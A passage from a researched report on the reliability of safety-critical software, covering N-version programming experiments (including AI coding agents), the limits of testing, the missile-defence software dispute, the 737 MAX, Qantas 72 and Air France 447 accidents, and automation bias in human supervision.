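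In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles group had counted faults in the code but never tested whether the programs failed together. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities, in which one of their critics had taken part. It again found that failures were not independent. The NASA result is their strongest answer because it did not depend on their own programmers. However, Ashmore and colleagues note that the main studies used students or hobbyists, and none tested software from a development process as rigorous as the one for aircraft.

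*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. It used the original specification and varied the AI model, coding tool and programming language.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 27 students | AI coding agents in 69 configurations |
| Languages | Pascal | Pascal, Python and Rust |
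| Versions admitted to the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures in a million cases | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million, one version | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, three versions voting | About 40 | 131 |

The average AI-written program failed less often than the average student program, but voting cut failures by only a factor of three for the AI versions, compared with about seventeen for the student versions. At least two AI versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Changing the model or the language did not remove this overlap in failures.

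Most of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. Two of the program's 15 launch conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. This requires the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them is enormous, whereas the smallest circle that contains them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the versions share. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times, which suggests that voting removed the mistakes particular to one version but not the shared one.

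Ron and colleagues see the results as strong evidence that the method is useful. A threefold improvement at low cost is worth having for most software, but it is far smaller than the formula predicts, which matters for a launch system. Separate versions also offer no protection if the requirement they share is wrong.

### What testing can show

Suppose that a program fails at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ times an hour. The chance that it runs for $t$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda t}$. After a clean run of $t$ hours, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that they cannot rule out is given by

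$$e^{-\lambda t}=0.05,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{t}\approx\frac{3}{t}.$$

Civil aviation's usual limit for critical systems is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing that a program meets this limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years for the first failure.

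For a system that runs continuously, the aviation limit amounts to about a 0.09% chance of failure per century. A nuclear response system might not need to meet that limit, but even a limit of 1% per century would take about 30,000 years of failure-free running to demonstrate.

Finding and fixing errors brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The errors that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the errors each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new errors,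 and Borning quotes an estimate that 20 to 50% of them do.

Computers have since become fast enough to change part of this argument. If 10,000 simulated copies of a program ran at 1,000 times normal speed, they would complete 340,000 years of testing in less than two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that such testing has become much more feasible, but point out that the test itself may then be unreliable, because the simulator may be unrealistic or the program that checks the answers may be wrong.

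The real failure rate is roughly

$$\lambda_{\text{real}}=\lambda_{\text{simulated}}+\nu q,$$

where $\nu$ is how often situations arise that the simulator leaves out, and $q$ is the chance that the software mishandles one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that such a situation occurs once in 20 years and the software gets 1 in 100 of them wrong. That adds one failure every 2,000 years, or about a 5% chance per century, and no amount of simulated running would reveal it.

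The situations that matter most for nuclear response software are the hardest to simulate. Borning noted that, as far as the public knew, nobody had ever tested the American and Soviet command systems with both sides on high alert. The only realistic test would be a series of severe crises, which would be far too dangerous.

Mathematical proof avoids the statistical problem because engineers can prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including those that no one has tested. In 1987 this worked only for small programs such as simple compilers, but researchers have since proved the correctness of an entire operating-system kernel. Proof is therefore a realistic way to remove coding mistakes from a small program that passes on launch orders. It does not help with wrong requirements, because it shows only that the code matches the specification.

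Software can be safe even if no one can prove that it is. According to *Design for Validation*, an official of the British aviation authority conceded that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls. The authority certified the aircraft anyway, and the A320 family has since flown for decades with a good safety record. But airliners fly every day, so engineers learn from minor failures and correct the software. Software that responds to a nuclear attack is not used routinely, so engineers cannot improve it this way.

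### The dispute over missile-defence software

This lack of practice was central to David Parnas's case against the Strategic Defense Initiative. Parnas, who had worked on software for the US Navy, resigned in June 1985 from a Pentagon panel on the programme's computers and explained his reasons in a series of essays. He argued that the designers could not know what missiles and decoys the Soviet Union would use, that nobody could test the whole system realistically before a war, and that a battle would be over too quickly for programmers to repair anything. In his experience, every large program needed repairs after its first real use. He concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the system, even if it happened to work.

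The remaining members of the panel disagreed, and in December 1985 they reported that the software was feasible if the designers gave up tight central control. They argued that battle stations acting largely on their own would need simpler software, and that engineers could test a few and infer how the whole system would behave. Other supporters pointed to the telephone network, an enormous computer system that worked reliably.

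Neither answer fully meets the objection. Inferring the behaviour of many stations from a few is safe only if they do not all fail together, and stations that run the same program might. AT&T's long-distance telephone network failed in this way in January 1990, when a single mistake in new software installed on switching computers across the network blocked about half of its calls for nine hours. Engineers then fixed the mistake, but Parnas had said that nobody could do this during a nuclear attack.

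A better reply was that missile defence need not be perfect, because a shield that stopped most missiles could still make an attack less attractive. Smaller defences also get realistic tests in smaller wars, as the Patriot did at Dhahran, and engineers can correct them afterwards. Parnas's argument is therefore much stronger against a shield meant to stop a full nuclear attack than against one meant to stop short-range missiles.

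The argument that an imperfect defence can still be useful applies only to failures to fire. A defence that misses one missile in ten may be worth having, but a single mistaken launch of nuclear missiles would be a catastrophe. Software that can start a launch must therefore never do so by mistake, and nobody can test it realistically either.

### Software that worked

The Space Shuttle's flight software is the best counter-example to this pessimism. Leveson describes the number of errors in flight as extraordinarily low, though she rejects the legend that the software was free of errors. The journalist Charles Fishman reported in 1996 that the last three versions had one error each in about 420,000 lines. At that rate, the ten million lines that NORAD was running in 1983 would have contained about 24 errors.

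Leveson attributes the result to the way NASA worked. Its engineers wrote detailed requirements before anyone wrote code, reviewed and tested every change with the same care, and kept records of past mistakes. NASA supervised the work closely instead of handing control to a contractor. Experienced programmers stayed for years and trained their successors. The computers had very little memory, which discouraged unnecessary features.

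These conditions are expensive, but a government could reproduce them for nuclear software. However, the Shuttle flew more than a hundred times, so its engineers could learn from real missions. Its record shows that engineers can make coding mistakes rare, but it is weaker evidence that they can avoid wrong requirements in a system that has never had to respond to a real attack.

Nuclear command has a good record too, as no false alarm or accident has led to a launch or an unintended nuclear explosion. Leveson credits very conservative engineering, in which designers used simple mechanical safeguards on warheads and kept software out of the most critical functions. This is plausible, although she does not test it against other explanations, such as cautious officers or luck. If she is right, the record supports leaving software out of critical functions but is little evidence of how well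 software would perform there. She expects designers will no longer be able to leave it out, and she would bar artificial intelligence from nuclear command because nobody can yet adequately assure its safety.

### How armed forces buy software

Ding argues that many military accidents begin years before anyone uses a system, when officials and contractors decide what to build. Armed forces usually buy software through the waterfall model, a fixed sequence of requirements, design, coding, testing and delivery. Operators first try the system near the end, when changes are slow and expensive.

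This leads to accidents in three ways. First, operators get confusing controls. Ding quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who tested an early Patriot control panel: "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. Second, developers do not learn how operators will use the system. In the Dhahran case, they misjudged how long crews would leave the computer running. Third, known problems go uncorrected.

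Ding supports the argument with four case studies. Three are accidents: the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988, Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, and the collision of the USS John McCain in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The fourth is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where the software performed well after its developers had repeatedly revised it with users. The cases show that blaming the crew can hide a mistake that somebody else made years earlier. Four cases cannot show how often the waterfall model leads to accidents, especially since most military software, including software that works, is developed that way.

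Ding recommends building software in small steps and revising it with its users. Leveson thinks this is wrong for safety-critical systems. She calls it nonsensical to say that engineers must build something before they can know what to build, and she wants complete requirements first, as on the Shuttle. Both want developers to understand how people will use the system, and both distrust leaving contractors to themselves. They disagree about whether that understanding should come from analysis beforehand or from repeated trials.

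Ding's approach probably suits the warning displays, while Leveson's suits the software that would start or pass on a real launch. Warning officers use their displays every day, so developers can watch them work, revise the displays and learn quickly whether a change helped. Nobody uses the launch software in this way, so each change would risk new errors without the experience that is supposed to make frequent revision worthwhile.

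## Aircraft whose software overrode the pilots

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, 189 in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) worked as specified but pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The main official accounts are the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) and the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by the Ethiopian investigation bureau (EAIB).

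### What MCAS was for and how it grew

The 737 MAX is an older 737 design with larger engines. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes so steep that the wings lose lift. Certification rules require that the controls not get lighter as a stall approaches, because lighter controls could lead pilots to pull too hard by accident. Boeing's tests suggested that the new engines and their casings would cause this problem. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. MCAS served both aims by pushing the nose down at high angles of attack.

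It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pulling the control column moves only the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabiliser's rear edge. Pilots adjust the stabiliser itself, which is called trimming, with electric switches on the control wheel or a hand-cranked wheel in the cockpit. A well-trimmed aircraft holds its course without any force on the column. But if the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevator cannot compensate for it.

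Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more movement at low speed. The stabiliser can move at most 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so the change cut the number of uncorrected activations needed to reach that maximum from seven to two.

The safety analysis did not fully account for this change. Boeing's engineers had tested an unwanted activation in a simulator, but only up to 0.6 degrees. They did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause it, or the other alarms that reading would set off. Boeing's pilots and engineers discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that a pilot would trim the aircraft back each time. Boeing told test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the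 American regulator, about the higher limit. But it did not update the stabiliser safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known.

Boeing also followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser by 0.81 degrees in that time, about a third of the new limit. If nobody intervenes, the system runs for about nine seconds.

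The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. KNKT links this to Boeing's decision to rate an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure, the next category, may happen only once in 10 million hours, and meeting that limit generally requires comparing two sensors. KNKT estimates that a sensor failed about once in a million flight hours on the MAX, which is too often for a hazardous failure, but that estimate rests on a single failure. On all 737s over 17 years, Boeing counted 25 false stall warnings, mostly due to these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million. At that rate, a single sensor might have looked acceptable even under the stricter rating. The rating probably mattered more because it meant Boeing did not have to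 analyze in detail what one bad sensor could do.

Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out of the flight manual and the list of differences from the older 737, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered any malfunction. American rules also prohibit manuals from including information that is unrelated to airworthiness or outside the crew's control. This reasoning is defensible for a system that works, but the discussions did not address the possibility that a faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly.

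### The crew that regained control

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX whose speed and altitude displays had repeatedly failed. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, concluded that an American repair company had most likely miscalibrated the sensor. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the readings, and the photographs he later supplied as proof showed a different aircraft.

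That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as flight 043. As it took off, the captain's stick shaker began rattling his control column to warn of a stall. The captain compared the displays, recognised that his own were wrong, and handed control to the first officer. While the captain was reaching for a checklist, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat noticed that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold.

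The captain then saw the stabiliser moving without any command. He treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency, and used two cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor. A few minutes later he turned the motor back on, and the nose-down movement returned almost immediately. He switched it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The crew had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find this solution, during which MCAS activated 12 times.

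The pilots landed in Jakarta with the stick shaker still rattling after about 96 minutes. The captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. In a separate company report, he added that the automatic trim had run in the wrong direction. He did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches in either report, and the maintenance log had no entry about the trim. Engineers cleaned some parts, ran tests that the aircraft passed, and released it for the morning flight. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the previous problems before that flight departed.

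### Lion Air flight 610

The next crew faced the same false reading. The times below are measured from lift-off. The stabiliser's position is given in trim units of about one degree each, and lower numbers mean a more nose-down setting.

| Time (min:s) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The stick shaker was already active, and the two pilots' speed displays disagreed |
| 1:53 | The flaps finished retracting, and MCAS ran for 10 seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again |
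| 4:47 | The flaps were fully up again, and MCAS restarted. It activated 21 times in just over five minutes, and the captain kept trimming back |
| 10:08 | The captain asked the first officer to take control |
| 10:20 | MCAS moved the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4 units. The first officer trimmed back for one second |
| 10:47 | MCAS moved it to 1.3 units, while the first officer pulled with a force of 82 pounds |
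| 11:03 | MCAS moved it to 0.3 units, and the pull reached 93 pounds |
| 11:06 | The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute |
| 11:14 | The recording ended |

The captain had kept the aircraft under control without knowing what was pushing the nose down. During those 21 activations, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 96 seconds, and the crew trimmed nose-up for about two minutes. In the last 54 seconds, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for only about 10. The captain had not clearly explained what he was doing, which may have made it harder for the first officer to continue.

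MCAS works only with the flaps up, so extending them had disabled it. No instrument showed this, and the crew retracted the flaps again without any recorded discussion. The first officer spent much of the flight looking for and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which addressed a symptom of the sensor fault but not the moving stabiliser.

### Why the usual counter-moves failed

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any electric nose-down trim. Boeing had to disable this while MCAS was running, because MCAS was meant to act when a pilot was pulling the nose up. The pilots could still raise the elevator, but the stabiliser kept moving to push the nose down. Certification rules allow a short two-handed pull to require at most 75 pounds of force, and the first officer eventually pulled with more than 100.

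The electric trim switches stopped MCAS but also reset it. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could start again if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. A pilot who trimmed only partly back was therefore worse off after each round. According to KNKT, the crew could have escaped by trimming all the way back every time, by using the cutout switches, or by not touching the electric trim. The last option would have prevented the reset, but nobody would have tried it without knowing how MCAS worked.

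The checklist for a runaway stabiliser included using the cutout switches, but it described continuous movement. MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and then paused. The large trim wheels in the cockpit spin noisily when the stabiliser moves, but the stick shaker may have drowned them out. Warnings about speed, altitude and control forces came at the same time. The MAX should also have alerted pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on this aircraft.

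The three-second assumption was partly right. On both Lion Air flights, the pilots pulled on the column within two or three seconds in response to the force they felt in their hands, but they took much longer to understand what was causing it.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first crash, Boeing and regulators told airlines about MCAS and how to counter it. The Ethiopian crew identified the right switches much faster than the crew of flight 043, but their aircraft still crashed. Times in the table are from EAIB and are measured from the failure of the left angle-of-attack sensor, shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019.

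| Time (min:s) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor stayed near 15. The stick shaker started |
| 0:39 | The autopilot engaged at the third attempt. It disconnected 33 seconds later |
| 1:16 | With the flaps up, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 1:38 | MCAS activated again, and the captain trimmed back |
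| 1:54 | The crew switched off the electric trim, leaving the stabiliser at 2.3 units |
| 1:59 | MCAS issued a third command, which had no effect |
| 2:37 | The overspeed warning sounded at 340 knots |
| 3:03 | The first officer tried to trim by hand and soon reported that it was not working |
| 4:27 | The crew had switched the electric trim back on, and trimmed up twice, briefly |
| 4:37 | MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabiliser to 1 unit |
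| 5:00 | The recording ended |

The crew used the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, which stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser far out of position. The pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds to stay level, and the nose dropped whenever only one of them was pulling. They could not turn the trim wheel by hand, because at high speed the air presses hard on the stabiliser and the elevator. To move the stabiliser, they had to turn the electric trim back on, which also let MCAS move it again.

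The Ethiopian flight might have been saved if the captain had trimmed the stabiliser back to 4.6 units before the crew used the cutout switches. On the Lion Air flight, electric trim moved the stabiliser by about 0.9 units in five seconds. At that rate, the Ethiopian captain would have needed about a dozen more seconds of trimming. The FAA's directive after the Lion Air crash mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the column force before using the switches, but as a note, not a required step.

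The engines also stayed near take-off power. The false reading had corrupted the speed data, so the automatic throttle had no valid command, and the crew got no explicit alert about this. They called out the excessive speed to each other but did not reduce power enough to slow the aircraft.

American investigators put more weight on the crew than the Ethiopians did. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the Ethiopian statement of probable cause, which begins with the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and the false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, in comments it published after Ethiopia left them out of its report. Ethiopia blamed the false reading on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture,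 while the NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane.

The Americans are right that recovery was possible and that airlines had received information about MCAS four months earlier. But Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* points out that regulators had required written instructions but no formal training. The crew had under four minutes to apply those instructions while dealing with a false stall warning, conflicting displays and rising speed. The crew of flight 043 succeeded, but they had an extra pilot in the cockpit and had kept trimming before they used the switches.

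### The repair

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing listed three main changes to MCAS: it compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots.

Curran, Kennings and Shin describe the repaired software in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*. The software stays off if the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. For smaller differences, it uses the middle of three values: the left reading, the right reading and the value it last used. A sudden jump in one sensor's reading therefore has little effect. The flight computers also check for stray trim commands.

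Boeing said the changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". The claim is credible for a fault in one sensor, since a 21-degree disagreement between the sensors would now keep MCAS off. If both sensors gave similar false readings, for example because of ice, comparing them would not reveal the fault. MCAS could then activate, but only once, and the elevator could still counteract it.

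### Simulating the old and new versions

Curran and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, rebuilt both versions from public descriptions and tested them in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. They checked the simulated pilot on 225 take-offs and 100 landings, and compared a simulation of the Lion Air accident with the real aircraft's recorded track. They then simulated faults in one angle-of-attack sensor, making its reading stick at a false value, differ from the true value by a constant amount, or drift steadily further from it. In separate tests, the simulated pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

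They searched for the point at which the pilot could no longer recover the aircraft, but did not measure how often each version would fail in service. The last column of the table shows their own proposed design.

| Test | Original MCAS | Repaired MCAS | Proposed MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor stuck at a false value | Lost from 17° | No failure | No failure |
| Sensor reads too high by a constant amount | Lost from 13.9° | No failure | No failure |
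| Duration of an 18° sensor error | Lost after about 40 s | No failure | No failure |
| Pilot's reaction time to an 18° sensor error | Lost after 2.8 s | No failure | No failure |
| Sensor drifts steadily | Lost from 1.5° per second | No failure | No failure |
| Pilot pulls the nose up too far | Lost from 51.5° | Lost from 46.3° | Lost from 51.5° |
| Pilot's reaction time after stalling at 50° | Lost after 5.6 s | Lost after 3.9 s | Lost after 5.6 s |

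With the original version, a pilot who reacted in three seconds, as Boeing had assumed, would have been 0.2 seconds too late. The exact figure depends on the model, but it suggests that Boeing's assumption left no margin. FAA training material describes four-second reaction times as common.

The repaired version passed every sensor test, which was almost inevitable because the researchers corrupted only one of the two sensors and the repaired software compares them. It did worse when the pilot caused the stall, because it pushes the nose down only once. Curran and colleagues conclude that Boeing replaced a fixed priority for the software with a fixed priority for the pilot, who can now override the software even when the pilot is wrong.

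Their alternative, SA-MCAS, gives neither the pilots nor the software automatic priority. It estimates the angle of attack in two ways from other data, such as the aircraft's speed and motion, and keeps an estimate only if the two methods agree. It then discards any sensor reading that differs too much from the estimate. If no readings remain, SA-MCAS does nothing. If the remaining readings show a stall, it can push the nose down repeatedly, as the original MCAS did. In principle, this method also catches two sensors that are wrong in the same way, although the tests in the table did not include that case.

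The simulated pilot was much less capable than the real ones. It reacted to most sensor faults after five seconds, turned the trim wheel by hand, and lost the aircraft after the third activation. Curran and colleagues note that the Lion Air captain used the electric switches and recovered 21 times in a row. They also write that the original design had no switch for cutting MCAS off, but the crew of flight 043 used one. The thresholds for the original version therefore probably understate what pilots can do.

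The table makes the case against the repair look stronger than it is. Airliners normally climb with the nose about 15 degrees up, so a pilot who reached 46 degrees would already have made an extreme mistake. KNKT describes MCAS as making the controls feel right near a stall, not as a system for helping pilots recover from one. Less help in a rare stall seems a reasonable trade-off for removing the fault that caused both crashes. Checking the sensors against an independent estimate is useful in any case, and Boeing could adopt it without bringing back repeated activations.

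### Qantas flight 72: three sensors and a filter

Comparing sensors does not always work. On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down, threw people against the ceiling and lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again and lost 400 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were injured, 12 people seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

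The A330 had three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to a unit that processed its data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in its 2011 report that one of these units had begun sending short bursts of false values, or spikes. The flight-control computers normally used the average of the first two sensors and compared each with the middle value of all three. If one of the two deviated, the computers replaced the current readings with the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then returned to the live data.

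This filter handled a single spike, and it permanently rejected a sensor that stayed wrong for more than a second. But if a second spike occurred just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the false value got through. In a hypothetical case where the faulty unit sent 50 degrees while the second sensor correctly showed 2, the average would be 26 degrees, which would indicate a severe stall. The computers' stall protection responded to such a value by pushing the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

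The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had caused a dive. It never established what had triggered the unit's fault. Airbus changed the filter. The weakness was hard to find in testing because it required both a rare hardware fault and two spikes a precise time apart.

The false command lasted only a few seconds, and the aircraft had plenty of height in which to recover. Lion Air flight 610, by contrast, was at about 5,000 feet when its captain handed over control, and its sensor gave wrong readings throughout the flight.

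### The A320 recall of 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. European regulators said the autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost only a little height. A possible cause was a malfunction in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

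Airbus announced on November 28 that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can change a number in a computer's memory by flipping a bit, such as from 0 to 1, without damaging the hardware. About 6,000 aircraft of the A320 family, more than half of those in service, needed a repair before they could carry passengers again. Most needed to return to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. By December 1, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 were still waiting for the repair.

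The vulnerability is better established than the sun's role in the incident. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation that day had been far too weak, and suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. Either could flip a bit, so the repair makes sense under both explanations. The override was also milder than the others, because the software moved the controls without a command from the crew but did not keep counteracting the crew's inputs.

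A new version of the software introduced a weakness into thousands of aircraft, but because the weakness came from software, Airbus could remove it from nearly all of them within days.

### Air France flight 447: automation that let go

Giving control back to the pilots can also fail. On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 was flying at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the flight computers correctly detected that the data was unreliable. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

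The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew mainly had to keep its attitude and power steady until the readings recovered, which took about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never responded effectively. At very low speeds the computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid, which silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

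The French investigators found that the pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The kind of stall protection that mistakenly pushed Qantas flight 72 down might have prevented this stall if the computers had had reliable speed data. The accident is evidence against a rule that software should always give way to people. It also means that a handover to the crew is safe only if the crew can quickly understand the situation.

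### What the override cases have in common

MCAS and the A330's stall protection were both safety features that responded as designed to a stall that was not happening. Each aircraft also had correct data that would have exposed the error, from the right-hand sensor on both 737s and from two of the three sensors on the A330. MCAS was not designed to use the second sensor. The A330's software used all three, but its designers had left a gap in the timing.

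In all the override cases, the software moved a control surface before any pilot had approved it. The crews noticed because the aircraft dropped or the column grew heavy, but no display showed them which system was acting or why. On the 737s, the bad reading that activated MCAS also produced the false stall warning and the conflicting displays, which hid the cause of the emergency from the crews.

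Pilots naturally pull back when the nose drops, but this did not stop MCAS on the 737 and had no immediate effect on Qantas flight 72. The 737 had a working off switch, but it stopped only further movement of the stabiliser. The crew then had to reverse the earlier movement, and on the Ethiopian flight they were by then not strong enough to do it by hand.

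## Why people may fail to stop the machine

A person who supervises response software may trust it and never question what it is doing. Someone who does question it may be unable to tell whether it is wrong, or may find out too late to act. The supervisor has to get past all three obstacles to stop an error, so the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{stop})=P(\text{doubt})\times P(\text{diagnose}\mid\text{doubt})\times P(\text{act in time}\mid\text{diagnose}).$$

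If each chance were 80%, to take an invented figure, the supervisor would stop only about half of the errors. The formula describes a person on the loop, who has to intervene to stop an action. A person in the loop only needs to doubt the machine, because withholding approval is enough to prevent the action. Lack of time or information is therefore most dangerous when the person is on the loop, while misplaced trust makes both arrangements fail.

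### Taking over from a machine

People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then suddenly taking control. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who tested Patriot's early control panel, reached this view over more than 35 years of work with that system. Major General Michael Vane described Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2017). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that staying alert while nothing happens is hard, and that operators who have not been doing a job themselves notice trouble later and respond more slowly because they first have to work out what is going on.

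Reaction times alone understate the problem. Pilots of the 737 MAX pulled back within about three seconds, but the crew that regained control took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find a solution. Nuclear warning crews have minutes, so the time they need to understand the situation matters much more than a few seconds' delay in reacting. There seems to be no public measurement of that time for crews taking over from response software.

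Automation also erodes the skills people need to take over from it. Hawley writes that simulators only partly solve this, because it is difficult to train people for the extreme situations in which they would have to intervene. A nuclear crew would probably lose practice in judging raw sensor data rather than manual skill, since stopping a launch might take no more than a phone call. As software does more of this judging, fewer officers will ever have done it themselves.

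### Advice that nobody can check

Bläsius and Siekmann argue that crews do not have time to verify a classification based on hundreds of features. They add that programmers choose the features and their priorities, or the examples from which the system learns, but cannot estimate how those choices will affect its behaviour in a particular alarm.

A second computer system may not help officials assess an alarm. In 2018 the German armed forces began a project called Preview, which uses AI to predict crises and wars from news, economic data and intelligence. Bläsius and Siekmann see no sign that Preview is connected to missile warning. But they suggest that officials assessing an alarm might have access to such a system, and that a prediction of war could sway them. The officials would then have two outputs that seem to confirm each other and no way to check either.

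In June 1980, American officers could reject NORAD's output because they had separate sensor data. A supervisor without such data can judge the machine's output only by a general sense of whether an attack is plausible.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads people to overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert (an omission error) or to follow the machine's incorrect advice (a commission error).

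*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on this question. The details here come from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students worked on a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

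Each student faced 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of them, missed six, and gave wrong advice on the other six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
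| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations, although the gauges in front of them showed the correct readings. Only one student rejected all six wrong recommendations. Yet the group with the aid did better overall, because the aid helped with the many ordinary events and did harm only in the few cases where it failed. That trade-off is good if all mistakes are about equally serious, but terrible if following a single wrong recommendation could start a war.

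The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%. They still relied heavily on it, which suggests that telling people about a system's faults is not enough to make them check it. Warnings may still help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting and finds that such warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI.

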